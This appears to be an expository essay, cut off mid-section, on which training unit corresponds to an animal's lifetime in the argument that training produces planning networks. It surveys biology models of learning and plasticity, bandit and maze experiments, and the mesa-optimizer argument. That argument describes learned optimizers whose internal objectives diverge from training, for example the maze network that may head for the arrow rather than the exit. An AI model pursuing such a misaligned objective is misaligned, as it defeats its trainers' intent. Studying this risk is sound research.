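# Whether an animal's lifetime corresponds to a training episode, a context window or a training run

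## The argument from animal planning and the three candidates for a lifetime

Researchers who study AI risk often reason from animal evolution to machine learning. Natural selection produced animals that think ahead, and training a neural network resembles natural selection in some respects, so training may produce networks that think ahead too. One version of the argument depends on how much the world changes during an animal's life, so applying it to a network requires a counterpart to that lifetime. The three candidates are a training episode, a context window and a training run. An episode may take a fraction of a second and a training run may take months, and a "changing world" means something different for each candidate.

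### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. The network produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and a procedure called gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Each round of changes is a *weight update*. For example, after a spam filter lets an advertisement through, a weight update can make it more likely to flag similar messages. A *training run* is the whole sequence of updates from random weights to the finished model.

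In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives rewards. Its experience is divided into *episodes*, each with a definite start and end, such as one game of Pac-Man. A language model has a *context window*, which is the text it can take into account at one time while its weights stay fixed. In a chat with an AI assistant, the window holds the messages so far and any documents the user has attached.

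Evolution and training can each contain one learning process inside another. The *outer loop* is the slow process that shapes a learner, such as natural selection acting on genomes or gradient descent acting on weights. The *inner loop* is the faster adaptation that happens within that learner. With sheepdogs, the outer loop is a breeder choosing each year which dogs will have puppies, and the inner loop is a young dog learning which sheep on its farm tend to bolt.

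The two terms are standard in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns each new one through changes in its activity. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that the outer loop learns a learning algorithm and that the inner loop is that algorithm. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the inner loop's interaction with one task a "lifetime" and allows a lifetime to contain several episodes.

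### The argument in four steps

1. A genome takes shape before the animal has met anything, and it has no room for a correct response to every situation that the animal will meet.
2. Where the world varies within a single life, natural selection favours animals that work out for themselves what to do, and some of these animals plan.
3. Gradient descent is also a selection-like process. It makes changes that improve scored behaviour, without any insight into the task.
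4. Gradient descent should therefore produce planners too, provided that the world varies within the network's "lifetimes".

A *planner* is a system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing the outcomes of several options. A commuter who pictures the bus and the train, compares their arrival times and takes the train has planned. The opposite extreme is hard-coded behaviour, which is fixed by the outer loop and does not adjust to the individual's experience. Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* gives the example of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In a mammal's digestive tract, the sugar maltose always arrives after the sugar lactose, and the strains that happened to activate the relevant genes in that order outbred the others. A reliable sequence and some genetic variation were enough to produce this behaviour, even though the bacterium looks as if it anticipates the maltose. If the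 sugars had arrived in a different order from one meal to the next, no single inherited order would have worked.

The argument skips over much of the range between that bacterium and the commuter. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) reviews and extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of creatures. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during life. Popperian creatures plan, testing an action internally before they perform it. Godfrey-Smith adds a simpler learner, which learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell predicted food. The nematode worm *C. elegans* can do this with 302 neurons. Researchers have found trial-and-error learning in fewer groups of animals, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it unclear whether any animals besides people are Popperian,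 though some mammals and birds may be.

Godfrey-Smith gives an example of how far a learner can get without planning. Wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will look for fruit the next time the wind blows. A trial-and-error learner that happens to shake the branch will shake it again. Only an animal that reasons about causes will see that the wind's shaking brought the fruit down and realise that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues built a puzzle box with the same structure. Two-year-old children worked out that they could produce the effect themselves, but New Caledonian crows, which are good at learning by reward, did not.

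All of these animals cope with a world that varies within their lives. That variation is a reason to expect some form of adjustment, but planning is only one form, and probably a demanding one. Mathematical models weaken the premise further, because in them variability alone does not make even simple learning worthwhile. The step from learning to planning looks shorter if planning is defined loosely. Dennett sometimes counted as Popperian any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tries. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlov's dogs would meet that definition, and that a real planner needs something inside it that assesses consequences.

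Research on planning itself gives better support to the animal half of the argument. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated encounters between predators and prey that rely on sight. Planning gave a significant advantage on land and almost none in water. They connect the difference to the massive increase in visual range that came with the move onto land. This is evidence that selection can favour planning in some habitats, but it also suggests that an animal must be able to perceive enough of what lies ahead for a plan to be useful, a condition the four steps leave out.

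Gradient descent resembles natural selection up to a point. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the required outward behaviour appears, then discusses how they differ. Two blind processes can produce the same outward behaviour through quite different internal machinery, so the resemblance alone is not enough to support the conclusion.

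### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how training might produce planners. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle; its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches among possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches among options, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*. "Mesa" is the opposite of "meta", because the additional search takes place one level below the training process rather than above it. A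 planner that emerges from training and ranks its options by an internal objective is therefore a mesa-optimizer, but a chess program whose engineers wrote the search by hand is not, because its search didn't come from training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is, roughly, genetic fitness. The human brain is the mesa-optimizer, with its own objectives. A couple who decide against having children may choose very well given what they want, even though the choice is very bad for their genetic fitness. The worry is that AI training could produce the same mismatch. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. If someone then places it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a capable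 network might head for either the exit or the arrow. Its behaviour during training would have been identical in both cases.

The argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* depends less on the evolutionary example than the example's fame suggests. A footnote calls it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it will not stand up to intense scrutiny. The main argument is about the diversity of situations a program must handle. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a program that searches. Chess has far too many positions for simple rules to suffice, but a program that searches can work out a good move in a position nobody has seen before.

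A toy model makes the reasoning explicit. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances and each demands its own behaviour. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can itself apply *x* bits of search to whatever instance it meets costs *f*(*x*) of them. The remainder goes into tuning fixed responses, and it has to stretch over all *N* instances. Each instance then receives

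(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this sum largest. Take some invented numbers: *P* is 1,000, and a network with 10 bits of search costs 500. With 10 instances, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, while the searching network manages only 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 instances, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the searching network gives 5 + 10 = 15. The advantage passes to search at 50 instances. The reason is that the tuning budget gets thinner as instances multiply, while the network can aim its whole search at the one in front of it.

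Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, including that the effort needed to build a search hardly depends on *N*. More important for the question of lifetimes, they call the definition of *N* "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. An instance could be a moment within a life, a whole life, or the setting in which a population lives, and the formula doesn't specify which. *N* could be 100 for one animal that experiences a hundred kinds of weather, or for a hundred animals that each experience one kind. The argument from animals treats these cases differently, because the variability is within a lifetime in the first and between lifetimes in the second. To apply the argument to a network, one has to say where a lifetime begins and ends.

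### What the argument needs from a lifetime

Three properties of an animal's life matter to the argument. The first is that it begins from a compact inherited specification. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses. A correction to the essay concedes that synapse counts are a poor measure of stored knowledge, but maintains that people must learn almost everything they know after conception. Hubinger and colleagues describe DNA as an "information funnel" because selection can shape the brain only through a short, indirect description, and a general method of search takes up less of that description than a long list of responses. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly, so a network that has to answer questions about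 a biology textbook it can consult may start with the contents already in its weights instead of learning from the book on the spot. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains from an ability to learn.

Selection also acts only on the outcome of a life, so it cannot correct a decision partway through. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly that in training, the base optimizer can change a network's behaviour only after the fact, whereas a network that searches can adjust to a new situation at once. The network has to handle the situation itself until the next correction. More frequent training shortens this delay but does not eliminate it, because, as Hubinger told Filan, even a model that trains continually must respond to each new piece of data before any correction arrives.

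Death then erases what the animal has learned (the *reset*). Offspring inherit the capacity to learn but have to learn the content again, so selection over many generations can improve that capacity but cannot simply accumulate what individuals learned. In humans the reset is incomplete, because language and other social learning pass some content to the next generation.

| Property of an animal's life | Training episode | Context window | Training run |
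|---|---|---|---|
| It starts from a compact inherited specification | Starts from the current weights | Starts from the current weights and a new input | Starts from the engineers' training code and random weights |
| Selection acts only on the outcome | A weight update often follows the episode's score, though some methods update sooner | In training, updates follow scored predictions; in ordinary use, none follow | Gradient descent changes the weights throughout; engineers judge the finished model and revise the code |
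| The end wipes what the individual learned | The network's memory state often resets, but some set-ups carry it over | The contents disappear when the window closes; the weights remain | A new run from random weights discards the old ones; a run that starts from a copy keeps them |

The boundaries are partly a design choice. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that live for a set number of steps, during which the environment may restart many times. Each restart ends an episode, but the agent keeps its memory state and so retains what it has learned. The outer loop scores the agent's total reward over its lifetime.

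Writers disagree about the right match. *Against evolution as an analogy* compares an animal's learning to a training run, while Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that neither has an exact counterpart.

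### One made-up word, three lifetimes

Suppose a user tells a language model that in her family a "tovel" is a cup of tea that someone reheats and then forgets again. A few messages later, the model uses the word correctly when it suggests that she check the microwave for tovels. It has learned the word without a weight update, which is an example of in-context learning.

Models can be trained to learn new words from context. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and Linzen (2025) trained models to read a few sentences containing a new word and then write another sentence with it. The same placeholder stood for many different words, so the models could not rely on a single meaning stored in their weights. Models trained on a child-scale amount of language learned new words about as well as a large model trained on orders of magnitude more text. Learning a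 word is not planning, but the result shows that a comparison with animals depends heavily on which unit counts as a lifetime.

If the context window is the lifetime, the model learned "tovel" during its life and loses it when the conversation ends. The word keeps one meaning throughout that life. Users introduce different words in other conversations, so the variation is between lifetimes. There would be variation within a lifetime only if the user changed the word's meaning partway through the conversation.

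If a lifetime corresponds to an episode, the answer depends on what the trainers count as one episode. If they score a whole conversation together, the definition and its later use fall within the same lifetime, so training can reward the model for having learned the word. But if each reply is a separate episode that starts with a cleared memory, the model loses the definition before it has a chance to use it.

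If the training run is the lifetime, the model meets thousands of odd words within a single life, so the variety that was spread across lifetimes now occurs within one. Gradient descent becomes how the individual learns, and engineers do the selecting when they compare finished models and rewrite the training code. The third step of the argument, which treats gradient descent as the counterpart of natural selection, then no longer holds. The conversation about tea takes place after the run has ended, when, on this reading, the model has no life left in which to learn.

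## Mathematical models of when it pays to learn within a life

Biologists have modelled when learning is an advantage, a simpler question related to the claim that variation within a life favours planners. In their models, learning is usually an advantage when the world differs from one life to the next but stays fairly regular within each life.

### Predictability within a life and between lives

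In *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished predictability within a generation from predictability between generations. The first is how well the early part of a life predicts the later part, and the second is how well the parents' world predicts their offspring's. Either can be high while the other is low, so referring only to "variability" conflates them.

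Suppose a bird lives on red and blue berries, and one of the two colours is poisonous. If red berries have been poisonous for thousands of generations, an inherited dislike of red works from the first day, and a bird that had to learn to avoid them would only make itself ill. Learning is useful if the poisonous colour differs from one generation to the next but stays the same throughout a bird's life, because no inherited preference is reliable and one bad meal teaches the bird which colour to avoid from then on. If the colour changes at random every morning, the environment varies more within a life than in the other two cases, but learning is useless again because a bad meal one day doesn't help the bird choose berries the next.

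Stephens's conclusion fits the middle case. Bergman and Feldman (1994) restate it in *On the Evolution of Learning* as the claim that learning gives an evolutionary advantage by handling sequences of events that change between generations but are regular within a generation. Variability therefore favours learners only when it occurs between lives and each life is regular enough for the animal to benefit from experience.

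Animals may not need to learn even when conditions change within their lives, if the change is predictable. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, consider a species whose members are all born in spring and all reproduce in autumn, when conditions are different. Every individual lives through the same large change, so a genetically fixed programme can handle it. Such a programme cannot handle change that is random and too fast for genetic evolution to follow.

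Fawcett and Frankenhuis stress that an animal's experiences must also carry information about the conditions it faces, so uncertainty alone is not enough to make learning worthwhile. Their example is Carroll and Corneli's comparison of two populations of the soapberry bug, in which males guard their mates against rivals. In Oklahoma the ratio of males to females fluctuates with the climate from one generation to the next. Males there adjust how much they guard to the ratio they have met, which they can do because the numbers of males and females a bug meets are a fair sample of the local competition. In Florida the ratio is more stable. Males there guard a fixed amount, and they did not adjust even when exposed to varying ratios in the laboratory. This is the pattern Stephens's rule predicts, but two populations can differ in many ways besides their sex ratios, so the comparison is an illustration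 of the theory more than a test of it.

The rule is also less settled than a one-line statement suggests. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. But they also find that models differ markedly in what they mean by "change", and that few studies test the predictions by letting animals or digital organisms evolve. The size and frequency of change may matter less once learning has evolved. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, small networks evolved the ability to learn only in some conditions. Where they did, neither the number of learning episodes nor the rate of learning depended on how large or frequent the environmental changes were.

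Some evidence suggests that the rule also applies to the networks behind language models. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) found that tasks that stayed stable in training led networks to store the answers in their weights, while changing tasks with reliable examples in the input generally led them to learn from those examples.

### A slot machine with two arms

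Stephens's rule leaves out how long a life lasts. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) includes it in a model of a two-armed bandit, one of the simplest problems in which learning is possible. The agent's life consists of *T* pulls, and on each pull it chooses between two levers, called arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm gives a random reward with mean *μ*, which stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives.

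Each life has its own *μ*, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, so σₚ measures how much lives differ. Within a life, individual rewards scatter around *μ* with standard deviation σₗ, which determines how hard it is to learn what the risky arm is worth. In Stephens's terms, *μ* is perfectly regular within each life, and σₚ controls how far the experience of earlier generations can substitute for learning it.

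An agent hard-coded never to pull the risky arm earns exactly 0. This is a good behaviour because the risky arm loses points in most lives. Alternatively, an agent can use its first *n* pulls on the risky arm to find out whether its life is one of the exceptions. Each of those pulls loses 1 point on average across all lives.

After *n* pulls the agent has an observed average payment, *r̄*. The best estimate of *μ* combines this average with the −1 that was typical of earlier lives, and gives each a weight according to how precise it is:

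*μ̂* = (−1/σₚ² + *n r̄*/σₗ²) / (1/σₚ² + *n*/σₗ²)

If the estimate is above zero, the agent plays the risky arm for the remaining *T* − *n* pulls. Otherwise it goes back to the safe arm and earns nothing more. The value of exploring therefore depends on how often, and by how much, the estimate will end up above zero. Seen from the start of life, before the agent has pulled anything, the future estimate follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance

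*s*² = σₚ⁴ / (σₚ² + σₗ²/*n*)

The quantity *s* measures how far exploration is likely to shift the agent's estimate of *μ*. With few or noisy pulls, *s* is close to zero and the estimate stays near −1. With many pulls, *s* approaches σₚ because the agent learns *μ* almost exactly.

The remaining step is to average the estimate over the cases in which it is positive and count the others as zero. For a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation *s*, the answer is *s*φ(1/*s*) − Φ(−1/*s*), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The expected return of a life with *n* exploratory pulls is then

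−*n* + (*T* − *n*) [*s*φ(1/*s*) − Φ(−1/*s*)]

The first term is the expected loss from exploring. The bracket is the agent's expected reward per pull afterwards. Lange and Sprekeler describe the same trade-off but evaluate it by numerical integration. Their appendix also overstates the variance of the estimate, which leads them to understate the value of exploring, so exact values from the formula may not match their plots.

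With σₚ = 1 and σₗ = 2, the risky arm is better in about 16% of lives, and *s*² simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 4). Four exploratory pulls give *s*² = 0.5 and a bracket of about 0.025 points per pull. In a life of 100 pulls, the agent gives up 4 points to explore and gains on average 96 × 0.025, or about 2.4, for a net loss of 1.6 points. Every other choice of *n* also produces a loss. In a life of 1,000 pulls, the best choice is 17 exploratory pulls, though 16 or 18 do almost as well. The bracket is then about 0.060, and the agent gives up 17 points to gain about 59, for a net gain of 42.3. Exploration first breaks even in a life of about 163 pulls, with four of them exploratory.

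| Length of life (*T*) | Best number of exploratory pulls | Expected return | Expected return of an agent that knows *μ* from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 163 | 0 or 4 | about 0 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 42.3 | 83.3 |
| 10,000 | about 63 | about 693 | 833 |

The arms are the same in every row, with equal variation between lives and equally noisy rewards. Yet in the model, hard-coded behaviour is better for the short life and learning is better for the long one. Even with complete knowledge of everything else about this world, we couldn't say whether evolution or training should produce a learner without knowing what counts as a lifetime.

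Whether a network should explore can depend solely on how its pulls are divided into lives. Suppose it plays ten episodes of 100 pulls, with the same risky arm in each. If its memory survives the breaks between episodes, the network has one life of 1,000 pulls, and exploring the arm for 17 pulls near the start is worthwhile. It has ten lives of 100 pulls if a reset wipes its memory after each episode, and it then does better to avoid the risky arm in every life.

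The calculation fixes *n* in advance, but an agent can instead pull the risky arm once and make five more pulls only if the first reward is above zero. It then stops after a single pull in about two lives out of three, which reduces its losses in unlucky lives, and in a life of 100 pulls it comes out about 0.9 points ahead. The claim that exploration is not worthwhile at *T* = 100 therefore applies only to agents that fix *n* beforehand. An agent that can decide after each pull needs a shorter life for exploration to be worthwhile, but there is still a minimum. Its first pull loses 1 point on average, and even perfect knowledge of *μ* would gain it only 0.083 points per pull from then on, so no method of exploring can recover the loss in a life of 13 pulls or fewer.

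Noisier rewards steeply raise the length of life at which exploring becomes worthwhile. If rewards barely varied around *μ*, one pull would reveal it, and exploring would be worthwhile in any life of 14 pulls or more. A committed explorer needs a life of about 163 pulls with σₗ = 2, and about 650 with σₗ = 4. Smaller differences between lives also raise the threshold. With σₚ = 0.5 and σₗ = 2, an agent that knew *μ* from birth would gain only about 4 points over a life of 1,000 pulls, and no number of exploratory pulls chosen in advance would gain more than it loses.

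There are two reasons to hard-code a behaviour. The familiar one is that the behaviour suits nearly every life. Lange and Sprekeler add that hard-coding can also be best where adapting would bring large benefits, if the individual could not learn what it needs in time to use it. Rigid behaviour therefore doesn't show that a creature's world is uniform, because its life may be short compared with the time learning would take.

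Models of animal development contain the same trade-off. Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe a model by Frankenhuis and Panchanathan in which a young animal does not know whether it was born into a safe or a dangerous place. At each of a fixed number of steps, it can either sample a cue or build its body to be faster or better armoured. The best strategy is to sample early and then specialise. Animals whose first cues agree stop sampling sooner. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* also gives development a fixed length, and notes that plasticity (adjustment to the conditions an individual meets, which includes learning but also much else) may stop near the end because too little time remains to revise an estimate and change course. That model holds the environment constant throughout life, as the bandit model does, but according to its discussion this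 assumption is less plausible for long-lived animals.

Lange and Sprekeler did not analyze a world that changes during a life, but they suspect that the time for which conditions persist would then take the role of the lifetime in their model. If they are right, a risky arm that draws a new mean every 100 pulls would make a life of 1,000 pulls resemble ten short lives, and committed exploration would no longer be worthwhile. More variability within the life would then have reduced the value of learning. Slow change does not have this effect, because an animal can learn the current conditions, benefit from them for a while and then learn again.

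The variability claim is therefore more accurate with three conditions. Learning is advantageous when lives, or long stretches of a life, differ in ways that the outer loop cannot prepare them for, when experience is informative about those differences, and when conditions then last long enough for the individual to gain more from what it learned than it lost while learning.

### Networks that learn whether to learn

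The formula describes an ideal agent that knows σₚ, σₗ and *T*. Lange and Sprekeler also trained networks on the bandit problem to see whether an outer loop of gradient descent would produce the same behaviour without being given the answer. They used meta-reinforcement learning and updated the weights only between lives, so a network could learn about the risky arm during a life only through its memory state. At every pull, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and a clock reading.

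To measure exploration, they tested the finished networks on machines whose risky arm always had a mean of −1, making it the worse arm, so any pull of it served to gather information. As predicted, the networks explored before settling on an arm where learning was optimal in the theory, and took the safe arm from the start where it was not. Learning also spread to noisier machines when the lifetime grew, as the theory predicted. This agreement concerns the overall pattern more than the exact number of pulls, because a trained network can stop exploring early and the theory's ideal agent cannot.

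The two kinds of network also differed in their internal activity. In a network that learned within each life, the memory state moved towards one of two resting points, depending on which arm was better in that life. In a network trained where learning was not worthwhile, the memory state settled at a single point, and the network chose the safe arm even in lives where the risky one was better.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks for lives of 100 pulls, with settings that slightly favored learning. The networks differed only in their random starting conditions, yet some never touched the risky arm while others explored it to varying degrees. This happened because both strategies are local optima. A network that never explores does worse if it starts exploring a little, because a few noisy pulls lose points and reveal too little, so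 small improvements do not lead it to the other strategy. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. Inferring what training will produce from what would be best can therefore fail when the advantage is small, even if the calculation of what would be best is correct.

A second experiment used a maze of six by six squares. The agent could not see the rewards and had to find them by walking into them. A small reward was in the same place in every life. A medium one could be in any of five places and a large one in any of eleven, along the far edges, but neither moved during a life. Each time the agent found a reward, it went back to the starting corner and could set out again, so it could use an early discovery many times.

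Agents trained with short lives repeatedly walked to the small, safe reward. With longer lives they began to search for the medium reward, and with the longest they explored the distant squares for the large one. Agents trained on lives of 10, 20 and 50 steps showed typical examples of these three strategies. The maze had the same rewards and uncertainty in every case, and each strategy was a sensible use of the time available, so none of the agents was simply better than the others.

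Lange and Sprekeler saw "clear hallmarks of model-based behavior" in the maze agents, meaning behaviour that draws on an internal model of how the maze works. After finding the large reward, an agent returned to it by a shorter route than the one it first took. When too little time was left to reach that reward again, the agent headed for the small one nearby. This looks much like planning, but a learned rule that links the time remaining to a destination could also produce it.

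When Lange and Sprekeler tested their agents on lives longer or shorter than the ones used in training, the agents' reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. An agent trained on short lives kept collecting the small reward even when it had ample time to search for the large one. The researchers point out that this could cause problems in robotics. Engineers may want a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, and so train it in simulation with a short horizon, but a short horizon also tends to produce a robot that hardly learns at all. For the argument from animals, this implies that the relevant lifetime is the one the network had during training, since running a trained network for longer does not make it learn as it would have if trained on longer lives.

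### When each individual meets only one environment

The bandit model gives the best strategy, which can then be compared with the one training finds. Natural selection has a further difficulty in finding the best strategy, because it compares individuals only in the conditions they meet. An animal that could cope with ten environments but lives in one gains nothing from being able to cope with the other nine, and if that ability reduces its fitness at all, a specialist should outcompete it. On this reasoning, selection can favour flexibility only when individuals meet several environments during their lives. That would be a good argument for treating within-lifetime variability as central again.

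Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated this situation and found that the reasoning fails. Their organisms do not learn by trial and error. Each one reads a single cue from its surroundings and develops accordingly, as a ladybird may develop darker wing cases in the cold. The rule is

*P* = *a* + *bC*

where *C* is the cue, *P* is the resulting trait, and the organism inherits *a* and *b* from its parent with small random mutations. If *b* is zero, the organism ignores the cue and develops the same way everywhere. There were ten environments, each with its own cue and its own ideal trait, and one particular pair of values for *a* and *b* produced the right trait in all ten. Any departure of *b* from zero carried a penalty in fitness, so within any one environment a non-plastic organism with the right trait would always beat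 a plastic one.

When individuals met ten environments in a single life, a population of 1,000 evolved the ideal rule in fewer than 3,000 generations, as expected. When the environment changed once every 4,000 generations on average, plasticity failed to persist. After each change, the population first moved towards the new ideal by altering both *a* and *b*. Once the population had the right trait, selection removed its dependence on the cue, because that dependence carried a fitness penalty. The population then had to adapt again at the next change. But when the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the ideal rule, even though no individual experienced more than one environment and plasticity carried a fitness penalty in each.

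Rago and colleagues tested whether plastic families had won by outcompeting non-plastic ones over many generations. They repeated the simulation with only one genotype in existence at a time, which each new mutation either replaced at once or failed to replace. The results were practically the same, which ruled out that explanation. They instead explain the result by the "learning rate", a machine learning term for how much a system changes in response to each example. A population that changes a lot in each environment has time to reach the local ideal and lose its plasticity. If it changes only a little, it still has the plasticity that helped in the last environment when the next one arrives, and can build on it.

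They tested this explanation by going back to the slow world, where the environment changed every 4,000 generations, and making the typical mutation a hundred times smaller. The population now evolved the ideal plastic rule, though it took much longer. Plasticity was the better long-term strategy in all of these simulations, so the populations that could adapt fastest to each environment ended up with the worse solution.

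These results partly fit Stephens's rule, because each life is regular and lives differ. But they show that the effect of those differences depends on the speed of the outer loop. In the world that changes every 4,000 generations, selection favours fixed traits when mutations are large and plasticity when they are small. Engineers make a comparable choice in training when they decide how large the weight updates are and how long a network stays on one kind of data, so a description of the data alone may not be enough to predict whether the trained network will be flexible.

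It is unclear how far the finding extends. The model used a reliable cue and a single linear rule, which made plasticity unusually easy to evolve, whereas trial-and-error learning would need far more machinery. The penalty on plasticity is also somewhat artificial. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real organisms have found no such cost for most of the traits examined, but they argue that misleading cues would create a similar conflict between the short and the long term. Without such a cost or conflict, plasticity evolves in their model regardless of the learning rate, which affects only how long it takes.

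### Planning against habit in a chase

In the models described so far, variation within a life does little to favour flexible behaviour. It matters much more in Mugan and MacIver's simulations of planning. The advantage they reported for planning on land depends on the details of the terrain and comes from variation within a single encounter with a predator.

The simulated prey had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety. The predator moved about one and a half times as fast on average, pursuing the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moving roughly at random. Before each step, a planning prey imagined sequences of moves by both animals, covering up to 5,000 positions. A full search let it look about six moves ahead, on a journey of at least fourteen. A habit-driven prey chose from a library of complete routes that had led planning prey to safety, favouring those that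 had worked well, and followed its chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

In open terrain, habit did as well as planning because the successful routes were all similar, mostly running along the edges. Habit also did as well in very dense clutter, where obstacles left few routes. Planning did clearly better at intermediate densities, where open patches alternated with cover, somewhat as in a savanna. Here a prey could slip behind an obstacle, see which way the predator went and leave on the other side, and a stored route could not specify that side in advance. When Mugan and MacIver restricted how far the prey could see in this terrain, the planner survived no more often than a habit-driven prey with long sight.

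Planning was also unnecessary for much of the journey. Prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that planned at every step. The time available for planning matters too. Mugan and MacIver estimate that an animal has about a second to decide in water, where it cannot see far, and at least a hundred times longer on land.

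This is consistent with the models of learning, which require a life to be regular, because only the animals' positions change from one second to the next during the chase. The obstacles stay where they are, and the prey knows the map and has an accurate model of how the predator behaves. If the map or the predator's habits also changed at random during the encounter, the futures the prey imagines would be wrong and planning would lose its value. In these simulations, planning gains its advantage when the situation varies under constant rules, rather than when the rules themselves vary. An animal can meet all the variation that planning needs in a single chase, which is a tiny part of its life.

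The simulations give this conclusion only limited support. Mugan and MacIver built both kinds of prey by hand, so their results show which kind would survive more often but leave open whether selection or training would lead from one to the other. They also modelled habit very rigidly, as a fixed route. Many real animals react to where a predator is at each moment without imagining the future, and prey with a good set of such reactions might have closed much of the gap in survival. The comparison therefore shows that a fixed route is not enough in patchy terrain, but not that planning is necessary.

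## What each choice of lifetime predicts about planners

Models of learning and simulations of a chase both take the boundaries of a life as given. For a network, those boundaries depend on when weight updates arrive. If an update can supply what the network lacks before it has to act, training puts little pressure on the network to work things out for itself. If the update would come too late, the network must already contain whatever it needs to work them out.

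### Why a weight update comes too late

Evan Hubinger made this argument in 2020 in an online exchange with Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Much of the exchange appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. They were discussing why a network trained by reinforcement would develop a second learning process in its own activity when gradient descent was already improving it. Hubinger answered that the training algorithm learns from an episode only after the network has taken all its actions, whereas a process inside the network can use the start of an episode to do better in the rest of it.

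Mikulik objected that trainers can update the weights after every observation, and suspected that a network with memory, trained this way on many bandit problems, would still learn to learn. If so, waiting until the end of the episode to update the weights cannot be the reason such networks learn to learn.

Hubinger replied that even the most frequent updates come after an action. At a fork in a maze, the network must turn left or right before the training algorithm has a reward for either choice. In the general version of the argument, if every good strategy for a task involves some operation, such as working out which corridor leads to the exit, either the network or gradient descent has to perform it. Gradient descent changes the network only after the choice, so the network has to do it.

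Mikulik accepted the point about order but doubted that it explained learning. If a network picks something up at one step and uses it at the next, a weight update could have made the same change in between. Only the calculation within a single step has to happen before any update, and Mikulik was reluctant to call that learning. Hubinger offered the counterexample of language modelling, where a model must work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense but did not accept that it required a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network.

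The timing argument is therefore weaker when updates are frequent. If the weights update after every step, the argument shows only that the network must do the current step's calculation itself. It also shows that the network must carry lessons from one step to the next if updates come only after many episodes. Mikulik gave a separate reason to expect networks to carry lessons between steps even when updates are frequent. Gradient descent is bad at tracking recent events, because each update moves the weights a short distance and the weights for "go left" may be far from the weights for "go right". A memory state can switch from one to the other after a single reward.

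In practice the delay is often long. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a network to find targets in small mazes and updated it after every 50,000 steps of experience. The network spent at most 500 steps in any one maze, so it went through at least 100 mazes between updates. An update could improve how the network handled mazes in general, but it came too late to help with the maze the network was in.

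### One maze game, four schedules

The timing argument shows when a network must do something for itself, but not whether it will memorise, learn or plan. That depends on what changes between updates and how much the network can see. Suppose a network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 250 steps, and shorter routes score better. Training updates the weights after each batch of episodes, and the network's memory state resets after each episode. At first, the network sees only the squares next to the mouse.

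If the maze stays the same throughout the run, training favours a memorised route. Every batch rewards the same turns, so gradient descent can store them in the weights. Exploring again would waste steps, and planning would at best produce the turns the network already makes.

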